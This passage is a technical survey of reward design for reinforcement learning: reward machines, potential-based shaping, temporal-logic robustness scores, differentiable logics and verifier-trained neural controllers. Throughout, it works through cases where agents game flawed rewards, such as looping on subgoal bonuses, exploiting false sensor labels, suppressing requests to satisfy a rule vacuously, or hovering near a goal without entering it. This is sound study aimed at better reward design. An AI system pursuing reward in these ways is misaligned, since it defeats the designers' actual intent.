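Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the fact that somebody has to program the reward function, so the learner may as well see the program. Their *reward machine* is a finite automaton with a reward on each transition. A separate program, the *labelling function*, looks at each step the agent takes and lists the events that occurred, such as "coffee" or "office". These events determine the machine's next state and the reward for the step. (In the general version, the reward can also depend on details of the step, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.)

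Their running example is an office on a grid. The agent must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without breaking any decorations by stepping on them.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | decoration | end of run | 0 |
| has coffee | office | end of run | 1 |
| has coffee | decoration | end of run | 0 |
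| either | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

As in the product construction for LTL, the policy sees both the agent's position and the machine state. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and alternatives, but not unlimited counting. They can also run forever, but if each visit to an accepting state earns reward, a policy that visits often can again score higher than one that is more likely to succeed.

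A learner that knows the reward machine can reuse experience. Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner records only that this step earned nothing, but the machine also specifies that the same step with coffee would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the learner one experience per machine state after every step, a method they call *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM). The extra experiences are accurate because the machine state doesn't affect how the agent moves. With tabular Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

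A second method trains a separate sub-policy for each transition of the reward machine, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. This method often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse policy. For example, the sub-policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary learning on the product. Over 60 trials on the office grid, CRM quickly learned to solve four tasks optimally and clearly beat ordinary Q-learning. The gap was larger on a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, where rewards are rarer. They also trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points. CRM reached about 9 laps per 1,000 steps and the sub-policy method about 6, because its sub-policies ran at full speed and overshot each turning point. Ordinary learning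 was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The sub-policy method did better than CRM when the robot had to run straight through five checkpoints. It reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable.

### Bonuses that add up to nothing

CRM can't help if the agent rarely earns any reward in any machine state, so designers often add extra reward for reaching subgoals. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 each time it picks up coffee and 10 for delivering it, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The robot is at the coffee machine, 10 steps from the office. Picking up the coffee and delivering it gives a discounted total of 1 + 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 4.49. If the robot can also put the coffee down, which returns the reward machine to "no coffee", it can repeat the pick-up every two steps. That gives 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26,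 so the best policy under this reward never delivers the coffee.

Raising the delivery reward to 13 would fix this building, but an office 20 steps away would need a delivery reward of about 35.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids this problem without any such tuning. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the underlying theorem in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s, and each step from s to s′ earns the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

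(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel. On an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. It thus passes Skalse and colleagues' strict test for a safe proxy.

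In the coffee example, suppose the potential is 1 while the robot holds a cup and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cup adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Dropping it one step later adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the loop of picking up and dropping the cup is worth 0. Each step spent carrying the cup adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and the discounted extra rewards also sum to 0 over a complete delivery. Delivering is therefore worth 3.49, all from the delivery reward. The shaping can still help, because the robot gets 0.9 for its first pick-up before it has ever found the office.

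If runs can end, all final states must have the same potential, normally zero, or the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) will favour some endings over others. Failure therefore can't have a lower potential than success. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can trigger any event, then negating each state's value. For the coffee task at γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9 before the coffee and −1 after it, so breaking a decoration earns an immediate 0.9 or 1.0. The best policy doesn't change, since a robot that wanders forever without coffee also collects a discounted total of 0.9, at 0.09 per step. But a half-trained robot that underestimates later rewards could start breaking decorations.

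The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. In experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on the grids but made the sub-policy method worse. In a continuous world of bouncing balls, where one network had to learn ten tasks, shaping made every method worse.

### Progress that never reaches the end

Subgoal bonuses can favor the wrong policy even when the agent can earn each bonus only once. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A robot must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order, avoid a yellow one, and finish within 25 steps. It receives a reward of 1 for the orange flag and 1 for the blue. One policy takes the blue flag after 10 steps and then runs out of time, for a discounted return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Another takes the orange flag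 after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34. The first policy has the higher return even though it never finishes the task.

A penalty for every step without progress makes this worse. Of the three policies that Kwon and colleagues compare, the one that walks straight to the yellow flag then scores highest, at −0.69, because failing ends the run and stops the penalties. The policy that leaves the task unfinished scores −1.15, and the one that finishes it scores −1.33.

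Their solution is to adjust the rewards during training. The reward for a transition is the amount by which it reduces the automaton's distance to acceptance. If the success rate is too low after a batch of episodes, the algorithm adds a large constant to the distance of every automaton state at least as far from acceptance as the closest one the current policy reaches. In the flag example, with a constant of 100, the step that completes the task then reduces the distance by 101 instead of 1. Under the same formula, the finished task would be worth about 13.9 and the unfinished one still 0.39. Kwon and colleagues show that after a finite number of such updates, the policy that maximizes reward makes the most progress possible.

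### Ranking traces

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton only to rank traces, so nobody has to choose a reward for each transition. A trace's score rises with the number of subgoals it completes in the right order and falls slightly with its distance from the next one. In each pair of traces, the higher-scoring one is preferred, and a reward model learns to give it a total reward that is higher by at least a fixed margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on this learned reward. In the static version, the traces come from a random policy and the reward model is trained once. The dynamic version keeps collecting traces from the current policy and updating the reward model.

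The experiments used four grid games, a car in hilly terrain and a warehouse robot. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the grid games, and both versions were competitive in the other two. On the car and the warehouse robot, both versions beat every baseline, including reward machines. But the reward-machine baseline gave a reward of 1 for each advance and subtracted 0.1 per step. This is not potential-based shaping, so the results don't show that ranking beats a reward machine that uses such shaping.

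Alinejad and colleagues also tested a score that adds up a value for each automaton transition, with the values taken from an agent trained in a simpler environment. Across 200 traces of a dungeon game, the score correlated at 0.87 with the reward earned. They then continued from the endpoints of 200 partial traces, and the success rate was 0.94 after traces that scored above the median and 0.73 after the rest. Some agreement is expected because the transition values are averages of a trained agent's reward estimates.

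The proof that the learned policy is close to optimal assumes that the rankings agree with the true objective. This assumption can fail even in simple cases. The grid games measure distance by counting squares and ignoring obstacles, so a trace that ends just behind a wall can rank above one that has almost gone around it.

### Refining a specification that is too coarse

Sometimes the specification is correct but gives the learner too little guidance. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) introduced in December 2025, rewrites such specifications automatically. It works on tasks made of "reach this region while avoiding that one", joined by "then" and "or". These form a graph in which each edge is a small task with its own policy. When an edge's success rate is too low, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries several repairs in turn:

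| Problem | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target region contains a trap | Keep only the part around points that runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| Runs often fail in a narrow passage | Mark the area around recent failures as unsafe | 30% | 75% |
| Route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint from the middle of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| Goal is unreachable from some starting points | Keep the starting points on the successful side of a dividing plane | 40% | 80% |

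If none of these works, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region in the graph. If the evaluation left out starting points from which success is impossible, the rise in the last row may partly reflect easier cases rather than better control.

On randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of DiRL, a base learner that explores the graph edge by edge, from about 20% to about 60%. The average running time also rose, from about 240 to 390 seconds. With another learner, LSTS, which spreads its effort across all edges, several edges never produced a successful run, so AutoSpec had nothing to build a repair from.

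Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a learner can't pass the new check by violating the original specification. But the refined specification can still contain the original's errors, such as omitting a parcel.

### Safety as a constraint

If the penalty for unsafe steps is too small, the best policy breaks the rule and accepts the penalty, like the robot that took the stairs. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL) (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) treats safety rules as constraints instead of penalizing violations. It finds the automaton transitions that lead to states from which the task can't succeed. The conditions that trigger those transitions become safety rules for the current stage, so a rule can stop applying once the robot passes that stage.

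For each action, the learner then estimates future reward, as usual, and the lowest safety margin the robot will have at any later time, which is negative if the robot will ever break a rule. The policy picks the action with the most reward among those whose estimated margin is above zero. High reward therefore can't offset a predicted violation, but the robot can still break a rule if the margin estimate is wrong. To cope with rare rewards, ACQL also uses *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels a failed run as a successful attempt to reach whatever place the robot actually reached.

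Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with CRM plus shaping and with the Logical Options Framework, which trains one policy per subgoal and charges 1,000 for each unsafe step. For a simulated four-legged robot, the average success rates after 5 million steps (5 million per subgoal policy for logical options) were:

| Task | ACQL | Logical options | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
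| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Endless loop, avoiding a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

CRM failed even on the tasks with no safety rule, so its results mostly reflect the difficulty of reaching distant goals without relabelling. Indeed, when Manganaris and colleagues removed hindsight replay from ACQL, its average success rate over all robots and tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. To test the constraint separately, they replaced the lowest safety margin with the usual discounted sum of costs, and success on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

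A policy trained with ACQL also ran on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, so this trial left little room for errors in the environment model.

### When the labels are wrong

Reward machines, RLAF, AutoSpec and ACQL all rely on a program that turns the state of the world into events or regions. If that program reports an event that didn't happen, the reward machine changes state anyway. After one false "coffee" event, it stays in the "has coffee" state until a later event changes it. This is a checker error, because the specification is right but the program that judges the trace works from false events.

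Training can make such errors more frequent. Suppose a camera in the office labels an empty mug as fresh coffee on one step in a hundred. A robot that waits in the office will eventually trigger a false "coffee" label, and on the next step the reward machine gives the reward for a delivery. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 0.07 and a real 30-step trip to the coffee machine and back is worth about 0.04, so the best policy under this reward is to wait in the office. CRM would spread the error further, since it uses the same false label to create an experience for every machine state.

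*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a related case in which rewards depend on the true events but the policy has to guess them. In its mining example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, and visiting the depot ends the run. If the robot mistakes another mineral for gold, it goes to the depot too early and fails.

Li and colleagues argue that a model can exploit common ways of handling uncertain labels. One is to round each label to its most likely value. A car that can't detect the traffic light while reversing will then treat it as green if it is green most of the time, so the car has an incentive to cross the junction backwards. Another is to track probabilities but treat every step as independent evidence. A cleaning robot outside a kitchen might start with an estimate that each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already.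 If it waits outside for 10 steps, its estimate that the dishes are clean rises to 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, although it has gathered no new information. They propose training a model to predict the machine state directly instead of guessing each event separately.

The reward machine may also be learned from noisy data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect labels, and that labelling errors lead them to learn incorrect machines. Its method, Prob-IRM, gives more weight to traces with more certain labels, and learns a new machine when the agent produces a trace that the current one probably gets wrong. It also bases the shaping reward on probabilities over machine states, so one doubtful reading doesn't count as full progress. Across several noise settings,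 Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent network without a machine. However, its probabilities depend on a model of the sensor's errors, and that model may be wrong.

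## Rewarding the margin by which a rule is met

An automaton that checks whether a robot reached the desk gives the same result for a run that stopped 10 centimetres short as for one that never left the corridor. Researchers in robotics and control have therefore used a number that measures how far a run is from meeting or breaking its specification. The sign shows whether the run met the specification, and the size gives the learner something to improve before its first success. But the number also ranks runs that all satisfy the specification, and under a conditional rule, a run can score highest by preventing the condition from arising.

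### A signed score for a trace

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) resembles LTL but works with measured quantities such as distances and speeds. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold. In *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, each basic statement is true where its own function h of the state is at least 0. STL's temporal operators have time limits, so a formula can require the robot to come within 0.2 metres of the desk within 30 seconds.

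The value of h already gives the margin for one statement in one state. The *robustness* ρ extends this margin to whole formulas and traces:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)) |
| φ or ψ | max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)) |
| if φ then ψ | max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)) |
| always φ | the smallest ρ(φ) at any step |
| eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ) at any step |
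| φ until ψ | the largest value, over all steps t, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t and the lowest ρ(φ) before t |

The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A result of exactly 0 is a borderline case.

Suppose the delivery robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the stairs and eventually come within 0.2 metres of the desk. Over four steps, its distances from the stairs are 2.0, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 metres, and its distances from the desk are 3.0, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1 metres. The smallest stairs margin is 0.3 and the largest desk margin is 0.1, so the run scores 0.1, the smaller of the two. If the run had ended one step earlier, it would have scored −0.5, because the robot was 0.5 metres too far from the desk.

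### Teaching a robot to make toast

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combined this score with Q-learning. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, applied it to robots with continuous states and actions. They dropped STL's compulsory time limits because setting too short a limit for one subtask makes the whole task impossible, even if the timing doesn't matter. They used the robustness of the finished run as the only reward.

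Li and colleagues simulated an arm with three joints on two tasks. In one, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, never return to one, and avoid three obstacles. They compared three rewards: robustness, fixed points for goals and collisions, and a tuned, weighted sum of distances. On the simpler task, the weighted sum did about as well as robustness. On the ordered task, robustness did much better than both alternatives, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed points. However, they judged every policy by its robustness, which favours the policy trained on robustness.

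A test on a real Baxter robot used a more neutral measure. The robot had to put bread in a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, and keep it open afterwards. After 80 rounds of training with 10 runs each, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 test trials, while the policy trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper. The test covered only one task and one hand-tuned reward. A better hand-tuned reward might exist, but trying all the possible weights on a physical robot would have taken too long.

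The printed reward formula for this task seems to contain a translation error. Under the definitions, the score for "touch neither the table nor the toaster" is the smaller of the two clearances, but the printed formula uses the larger, so a gripper inside the toaster would pass this clause as long as it was clear of the table. This may be only a misprint, since Li and colleagues generated their rewards automatically from the specifications.

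Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, built controllers that learn to predict how the system will move and choose actions that maximise the STL score over a short planning horizon. They tested the controllers in simulations of a pick-and-place arm and a car's adaptive cruise control. With this kind of planner, a plan can also score well because the prediction is wrong.

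### A score at every step

When a learner gets only one number at the end of a long run, it's hard to determine which actions helped. *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) used STL scores for reward shaping. According to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025), that method assumes a limited time window to reduce computation and doesn't put the measured quantities on a common scale.

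Adalat and Belardinelli instead compile the formula into a monitor that stores running minimums and maximums and gives a reward after every step. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the length of the formula. Every quantity has a value between 0 and 1, and the value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ. For a pole balancing on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians. If the policy breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, whatever reward the policy would have received from the other rules.

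They compared this graded monitor with a pass-or-fail monitor and with a hand-written reward in 12 standard environments. The measure was how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over all training episodes. Five of the results were:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Pass-or-fail monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
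| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor beat the pass-or-fail monitor in every environment except Frozen Lake, but it clearly beat the hand-written reward in only two. The huge gap on Acrobot is partly due to other changes. The graded version had an extra rule that rewarded upward speed, and it gave the goal a weight of 50 instead of 10. The gains on small grids were slight, which Adalat and Belardinelli attribute to distances that ignore obstacles, as in RLAF's grid games.

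Giving the score as a reward at every step also changes what the learner maximises. For an "eventually" rule, the monitor's score at each step is the best value reached so far. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps. One policy reaches a value of 0.6 after 10 steps and stays there, for a total reward of 90 × 0.6 = 54. Another takes 50 steps to go around a wall, with a value of 0, then reaches the goal and gets 1 for each of the remaining 50 steps, for a total of 50. The first policy gets more reward, although it never reaches the goal and its final score is lower.

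### Only the worst margin counts

Suppose a specification joins two rules with "and", and a run's margins are −3 and −2. The score is the lower of the two, −3. If the policy improves the −2 to −1, or even to +5, the score is still −3, so the learner gets no credit. This is called *masking*. The "always" operator has the same effect over time, because only the worst moment of the run counts.

Li and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it directs the learner to whatever currently holds the run back. But it only works if the margins are on comparable scales. Their gripper position runs from 0 to 100, while a reaching error might be a fraction of a metre. In raw units, if the gripper was off by 40 and the arm by 0.3 metres, the arm's error would not affect the reward until the gripper was almost perfectly placed. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper margins by hand to prevent this, and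 they warn that a learner may otherwise focus entirely on one subtask. The choice of units therefore affects the reward, even though it doesn't affect whether a run satisfies the specification.

Masking also matters when a training algorithm follows the gradient of the score, the direction in which small changes raise the score fastest. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, call a function *single-passing* if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative. Minimum and maximum are single-passing, and so is any composition of single-passing functions. The gradient therefore reaches at most one measurement at one moment, no matter how long the formula and the trace are.

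This can leave training stuck. Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or c), where each letter has a truth value from 0 to 1. With a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the score is 0.4, and the only small change that raises it is an increase in a. Once a passes 0.5, "not a" becomes the lowest value and the gradient pushes a back down. So a stays near 0.5 and b and c never change, although raising either of them would make a perfect score reachable. From random starting values, van Krieken and colleagues reached a perfect score for this formula in only 88.8% of cases.

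### Smoothing the score

One response is to replace the maximum with a smooth function that depends on all its inputs. A common choice, which Aksaray and colleagues used with Q-learning in 2016, is *log-sum-exp*:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The smooth minimum is the same function with the signs of all the inputs and the result reversed. A larger β brings both functions closer to the exact maximum and minimum. With β = 1, margins of −3 and −2 give a smooth minimum of −3.31. Improving the −2 to −1 raises it to −3.13, so the learner now gets some credit. Improving the −3 to −2 instead raises it to −2.69, so the worst margin still matters most.

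*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) reports that a smoothed score made learning much faster, and proves that it gives guarantees "similar" to those of the exact score. Any such guarantee has to allow for the approximation error, because the smooth maximum of n numbers can exceed the true maximum by up to log(n)/β, and so can be positive when every margin is negative.

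Suppose the robot must eventually enter a marked area, but it hovers 0.1 metres outside for 100 steps. The exact score is −0.1. With β = 10, the smooth score is (log 100 − 1)/10, or about +0.36. A robot that goes 0.05 metres into the area for one step and spends the other 99 steps far away gets a smooth score of only about 0.05. Training on the smooth score would therefore favour the robot that never enters, which is a translation error.

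A designer can avoid wrong acceptances here by requiring a smooth score above log(100)/10, or about 0.46, but the robot would still earn more by hovering than by entering briefly. Raising β to 100 fixes the ranking in this example, since hovering then scores −0.05, but a higher β also brings back masking.

### When preventing the request scores higher

The table of robustness formulas gives the rule "if a request is pending, serve it" the score max(0.5 − r, s − 0.5), where r is the strength of the request signal and s is the level of service. Both range from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 for each.

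At r = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the request is pending and the robot isn't serving it. The score is max(−0.4, −0.3) = −0.3. The robot can satisfy the rule in two ways:

- It can raise service to s = 0.7, for a score of 0.2.
- It can suppress the request to r = 0.1, for a score of 0.4.

A pass-or-fail reward would give these two runs the same reward. The margin reward is higher for the run that satisfies the rule vacuously, and service would have to reach 0.9 to match it. The same problem occurs when scores run from 0 to 1 instead of taking either sign. The rule then scores max(1 − r, s), which is 0.7 for serving the request and 0.9 for suppressing it.

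This only matters if the policy can influence r. A robot might lower r by driving out of radio range or blocking the corridor to the call button, even though it can't stop people from wanting parcels. Whether it learns to do so can depend on how well it serves requests when training begins. At s = 0.2, a small improvement in service raises the score, while reducing r has no effect until r falls below 0.8. At s = 0.05, the margins are −0.4 for suppression and −0.45 for service, so small reductions in r raise the score and small improvements in service don't. The robots most likely to learn to avoid requests are therefore those that start out bad at serving them.

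Capping the reward at a small positive value, such as 0.1, would remove the advantage of suppression, but suppression would still satisfy the rule. A more reliable solution is to measure r at a point the robot can't affect, or to add a clause that requires the condition to occur. In Li and colleagues' toast specification, the robot could easily satisfy the rule "once at the slot, keep the gripper open" by never reaching the slot, but another clause requires it to get there.

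### Rules as a loss

Researchers also use logical rules to train ordinary classifiers. The network's outputs supply the truth values, and a *differentiable logic* turns the rules into a loss. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) propose a common language for defining these logics, which are hard to compare because they vary and are defined with different degrees of formality.

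DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses 0 for "true" and larger positive numbers for worse violations. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its rules. The statement x ≤ y has a loss of max(x − y, 0), "and" adds losses, and "or" multiplies them. Adding avoids masking, since violations of 3 and 2 give a loss of 5, and reducing either one lowers it. DL2 has no separate rule for "if φ then ψ", which it treats as "not φ, or ψ". It also has no general rule for "not", and *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) attributes this to the choice of a scale from 0 to infinity. DL2 instead moves each "not" inwards until it reverses a comparison.

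Under DL2, the unserved request has a loss of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Either way of satisfying the rule reduces this to 0, so suppression has no advantage in the final loss, but the path of training still determines which solution the network reaches. From r = 0.9 and s = 0.2, gradient descent with very small steps ends at s = 0.5 and r ≈ 0.76, so the network satisfies the rule by serving the request. From r = 0.7 and s = 0.2, it ends at r = 0.5 and s ≈ 0.28, so the network denies the request instead. In both cases, training eliminates the violation that was smaller at the start.

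In a classifier, though, r and s are the network's estimates about its input. Lowering r changes the estimate of whether there is a request without affecting the request itself, and the new estimate may be correct.

### When denying the condition is correct

Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "all ravens are black". Suppose a network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black. Training can make the network more confident that the object is black or less confident that the object is a raven. Most objects that aren't black aren't ravens, so the second correction is usually right.

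They tested this on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. The rules included "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit" and "if x is a zero and y is the same digit, y is a zero", with versions for all ten digits. Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. Van Krieken and colleagues then compared several formulas for "if a then c", and measured how the gradient was split between lowering a (denying the condition) and raising c (asserting the consequence):

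| Name | Score of "if a then c" | Accuracy | Share of gradient raising c | Correct when raising c | Correct when lowering a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 93.6% | 99% | 0% | 87% |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | (never lowers a) |

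With the Reichenbach formula, 91% of the gradient went into lowering a, the truth value of a rule's condition. This happens because the gradient lowers a in proportion to 1 − c, where c is the truth value of the conclusion, but raises c only in proportion to a. For most pairs of images, a and c are both near 0, so the rule already holds, but the gradient still pushes a down at nearly full strength.

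The 98% in the last column is no better than chance. Two random digits are both zeros only once in a hundred pairs, so "these aren't both zeros" is correct 99% of the time without looking at the images. Van Krieken and colleagues count these updates as clearly better than chance only above 99%. For updates that raise c, chance is about 10%, so the Reichenbach formula's 73% is much stronger evidence of learning.

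Still, preventing the network from denying conditions made it less accurate. The Gödel formula differs from the Łukasiewicz formula only in never lowering a, but the network trained with it was 5.5 percentage points less accurate, and well below the accuracy of a network trained without rules. In the shorter *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), the same researchers trained a network with only the "both zeros" type of rule. About 95% of the gradient went toward denying conditions, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 95.0% to 95.6%.

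Two changes made the split more even while keeping accuracy above 96%. The first passes the Reichenbach score through an S-shaped curve, which weakens the gradient where the rule already holds. This raised the share going to consequences from 9% to 14%, with accuracy unchanged at 96.3%. The second changes how the loss combines the scores of all pairs of images. The 14% result came from adding up the logarithms of the scores. Using the root-mean-square error instead, which gives no gradient to rules that are fully met, raised the share to 46%, with 96.2% accuracy. But it made the updates less reliable, and only 72% of those that denied a condition were correct. Taking the minimum over all pairs reduced accuracy to 86.6%, because the only pair that gets a gradient may be an exception to the rule.

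For learning, van Krieken and colleagues recommend adding up logarithms and using the S-shaped Reichenbach formula with plain gradient descent. Their best network, trained with added rules about digits that sum to 9, reached 98.0% accuracy, below the 98.9% that a method without logical rules had achieved from 100 labelled images. Their best settings also take "and", "or" and "if" from different families of operators, which breaks some of the usual laws of logic. Two formulas that are equivalent under a formal checker can then have different losses, so the choice between them may change what the network learns.

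## Neural controllers trained on a verifier's counterexamples

A loss computed from a rule measures violations only at the states in the training data. A drone controller that obeys the rule at a million sampled states may still break it somewhere between them. Control researchers have therefore put a verifier into the training loop. It searches a whole continuous region for a state that breaks the rule, and training continues with that state added to the data. Once the verifier proves that no such state is left, the controller is guaranteed to obey the rule, but only in that region and under the equations of motion the verifier used.

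### A number that must fall

In a simple example, the system's state is a single number x, and the goal is x = 0. The next state is 1.2x + u, where u is the controller's push. Without a push, x grows by 20% at every step. The controller sets u = −kx, so the next state is (1.2 − k)x.

Nobody can simulate every starting point. Aleksandr Lyapunov's theory of stability, published in 1892, avoids the need to. It uses a function V that gives each state a number, and three conditions on a region around the goal:

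- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region
- V(next state) < V(x) for every other x in the region

If V meets these conditions and the system can't leave the region, the system ends up at the goal. V is then a *Lyapunov function* and a certificate for the controller. With V(x) = x², the value after one step is (1.2 − k)²x², which is smaller than x² exactly when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

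A *barrier function* B proves only that the system never enters an unsafe state. It needs B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state, B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and B(next state) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. If the system starts within 4 of the goal and anything further away is unsafe, B(x) = |x| − 4 is a valid barrier function for the controller with k = 0.2. But that controller never changes x, so it is safe without making any progress toward the goal, like the delivery robot that stands still in the corridor.

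### One pass through the loop

In the neural version, one network is the controller and a second computes V. Suppose V is fixed at x² and training has reached k = 0.1. The verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample, because the next state is 1.1 and V rises from 1 to 1.21. The loss at this state is the rise, 0.21, and its derivative with respect to k is −2.2. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 therefore moves k to 0.21. The next state is now 0.99x, so V falls everywhere except at the goal and the loop ends.

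This controller barely passes, and it needs about 230 steps to bring x down to a tenth of its starting value. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, which sets a minimum speed. With κ = 0.1, k must lie between about 0.25 and 2.15, and the slowest controller that passes needs 44 steps for the same reduction in x.

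*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes two ways to use counterexamples. The learner can add them to its training set, or it can follow the gradient of the worst violation.

A counterexample is a state where V rises, but the controller doesn't always fail there. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing away from the upright position to gather speed before it can swing up. If V is the squared distance from upright, V rises during a successful swing-up. Training therefore adjusts V as well as the controller.

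### The loop with neural networks

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, used such a loop to learn polynomial Lyapunov functions and proved that the loop converges. At each counterexample, an existing controller demonstrated what to do.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, replaced the polynomial with a neural network and dropped the demonstrator. They work in continuous time, so the third condition becomes V̇(x) < 0, where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The learner minimises the average, over its sample of states, of

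max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²

Each term measures how badly one condition fails. The verifier, a solver called dReal, then looks for a solution to the negated conditions:

|x|² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0)

The small constant ε excludes a tiny ball around the goal, where V and V̇ are so close to 0 that numerical errors would dominate. dReal is always right when it reports no solution, but a state it reports as a solution may only come close to violating the conditions. These false alarms don't affect the guarantee, because the learner computes the loss at each state itself, and a state that satisfies the conditions adds nothing to the loss.

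Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems: a pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, a hovering ducted fan with six state variables, and a two-link balancing robot with four. They report regions three to six times larger than those of the standard linear method. Verification took 2% as long as learning for the pendulum and 8% for the two-link robot.

The results depended on starting the controller from the linear method's solution, because random starting values rarely led to good controllers. The controller itself was almost always linear. For the fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly at the end to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

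### How much of the space the guarantee covers

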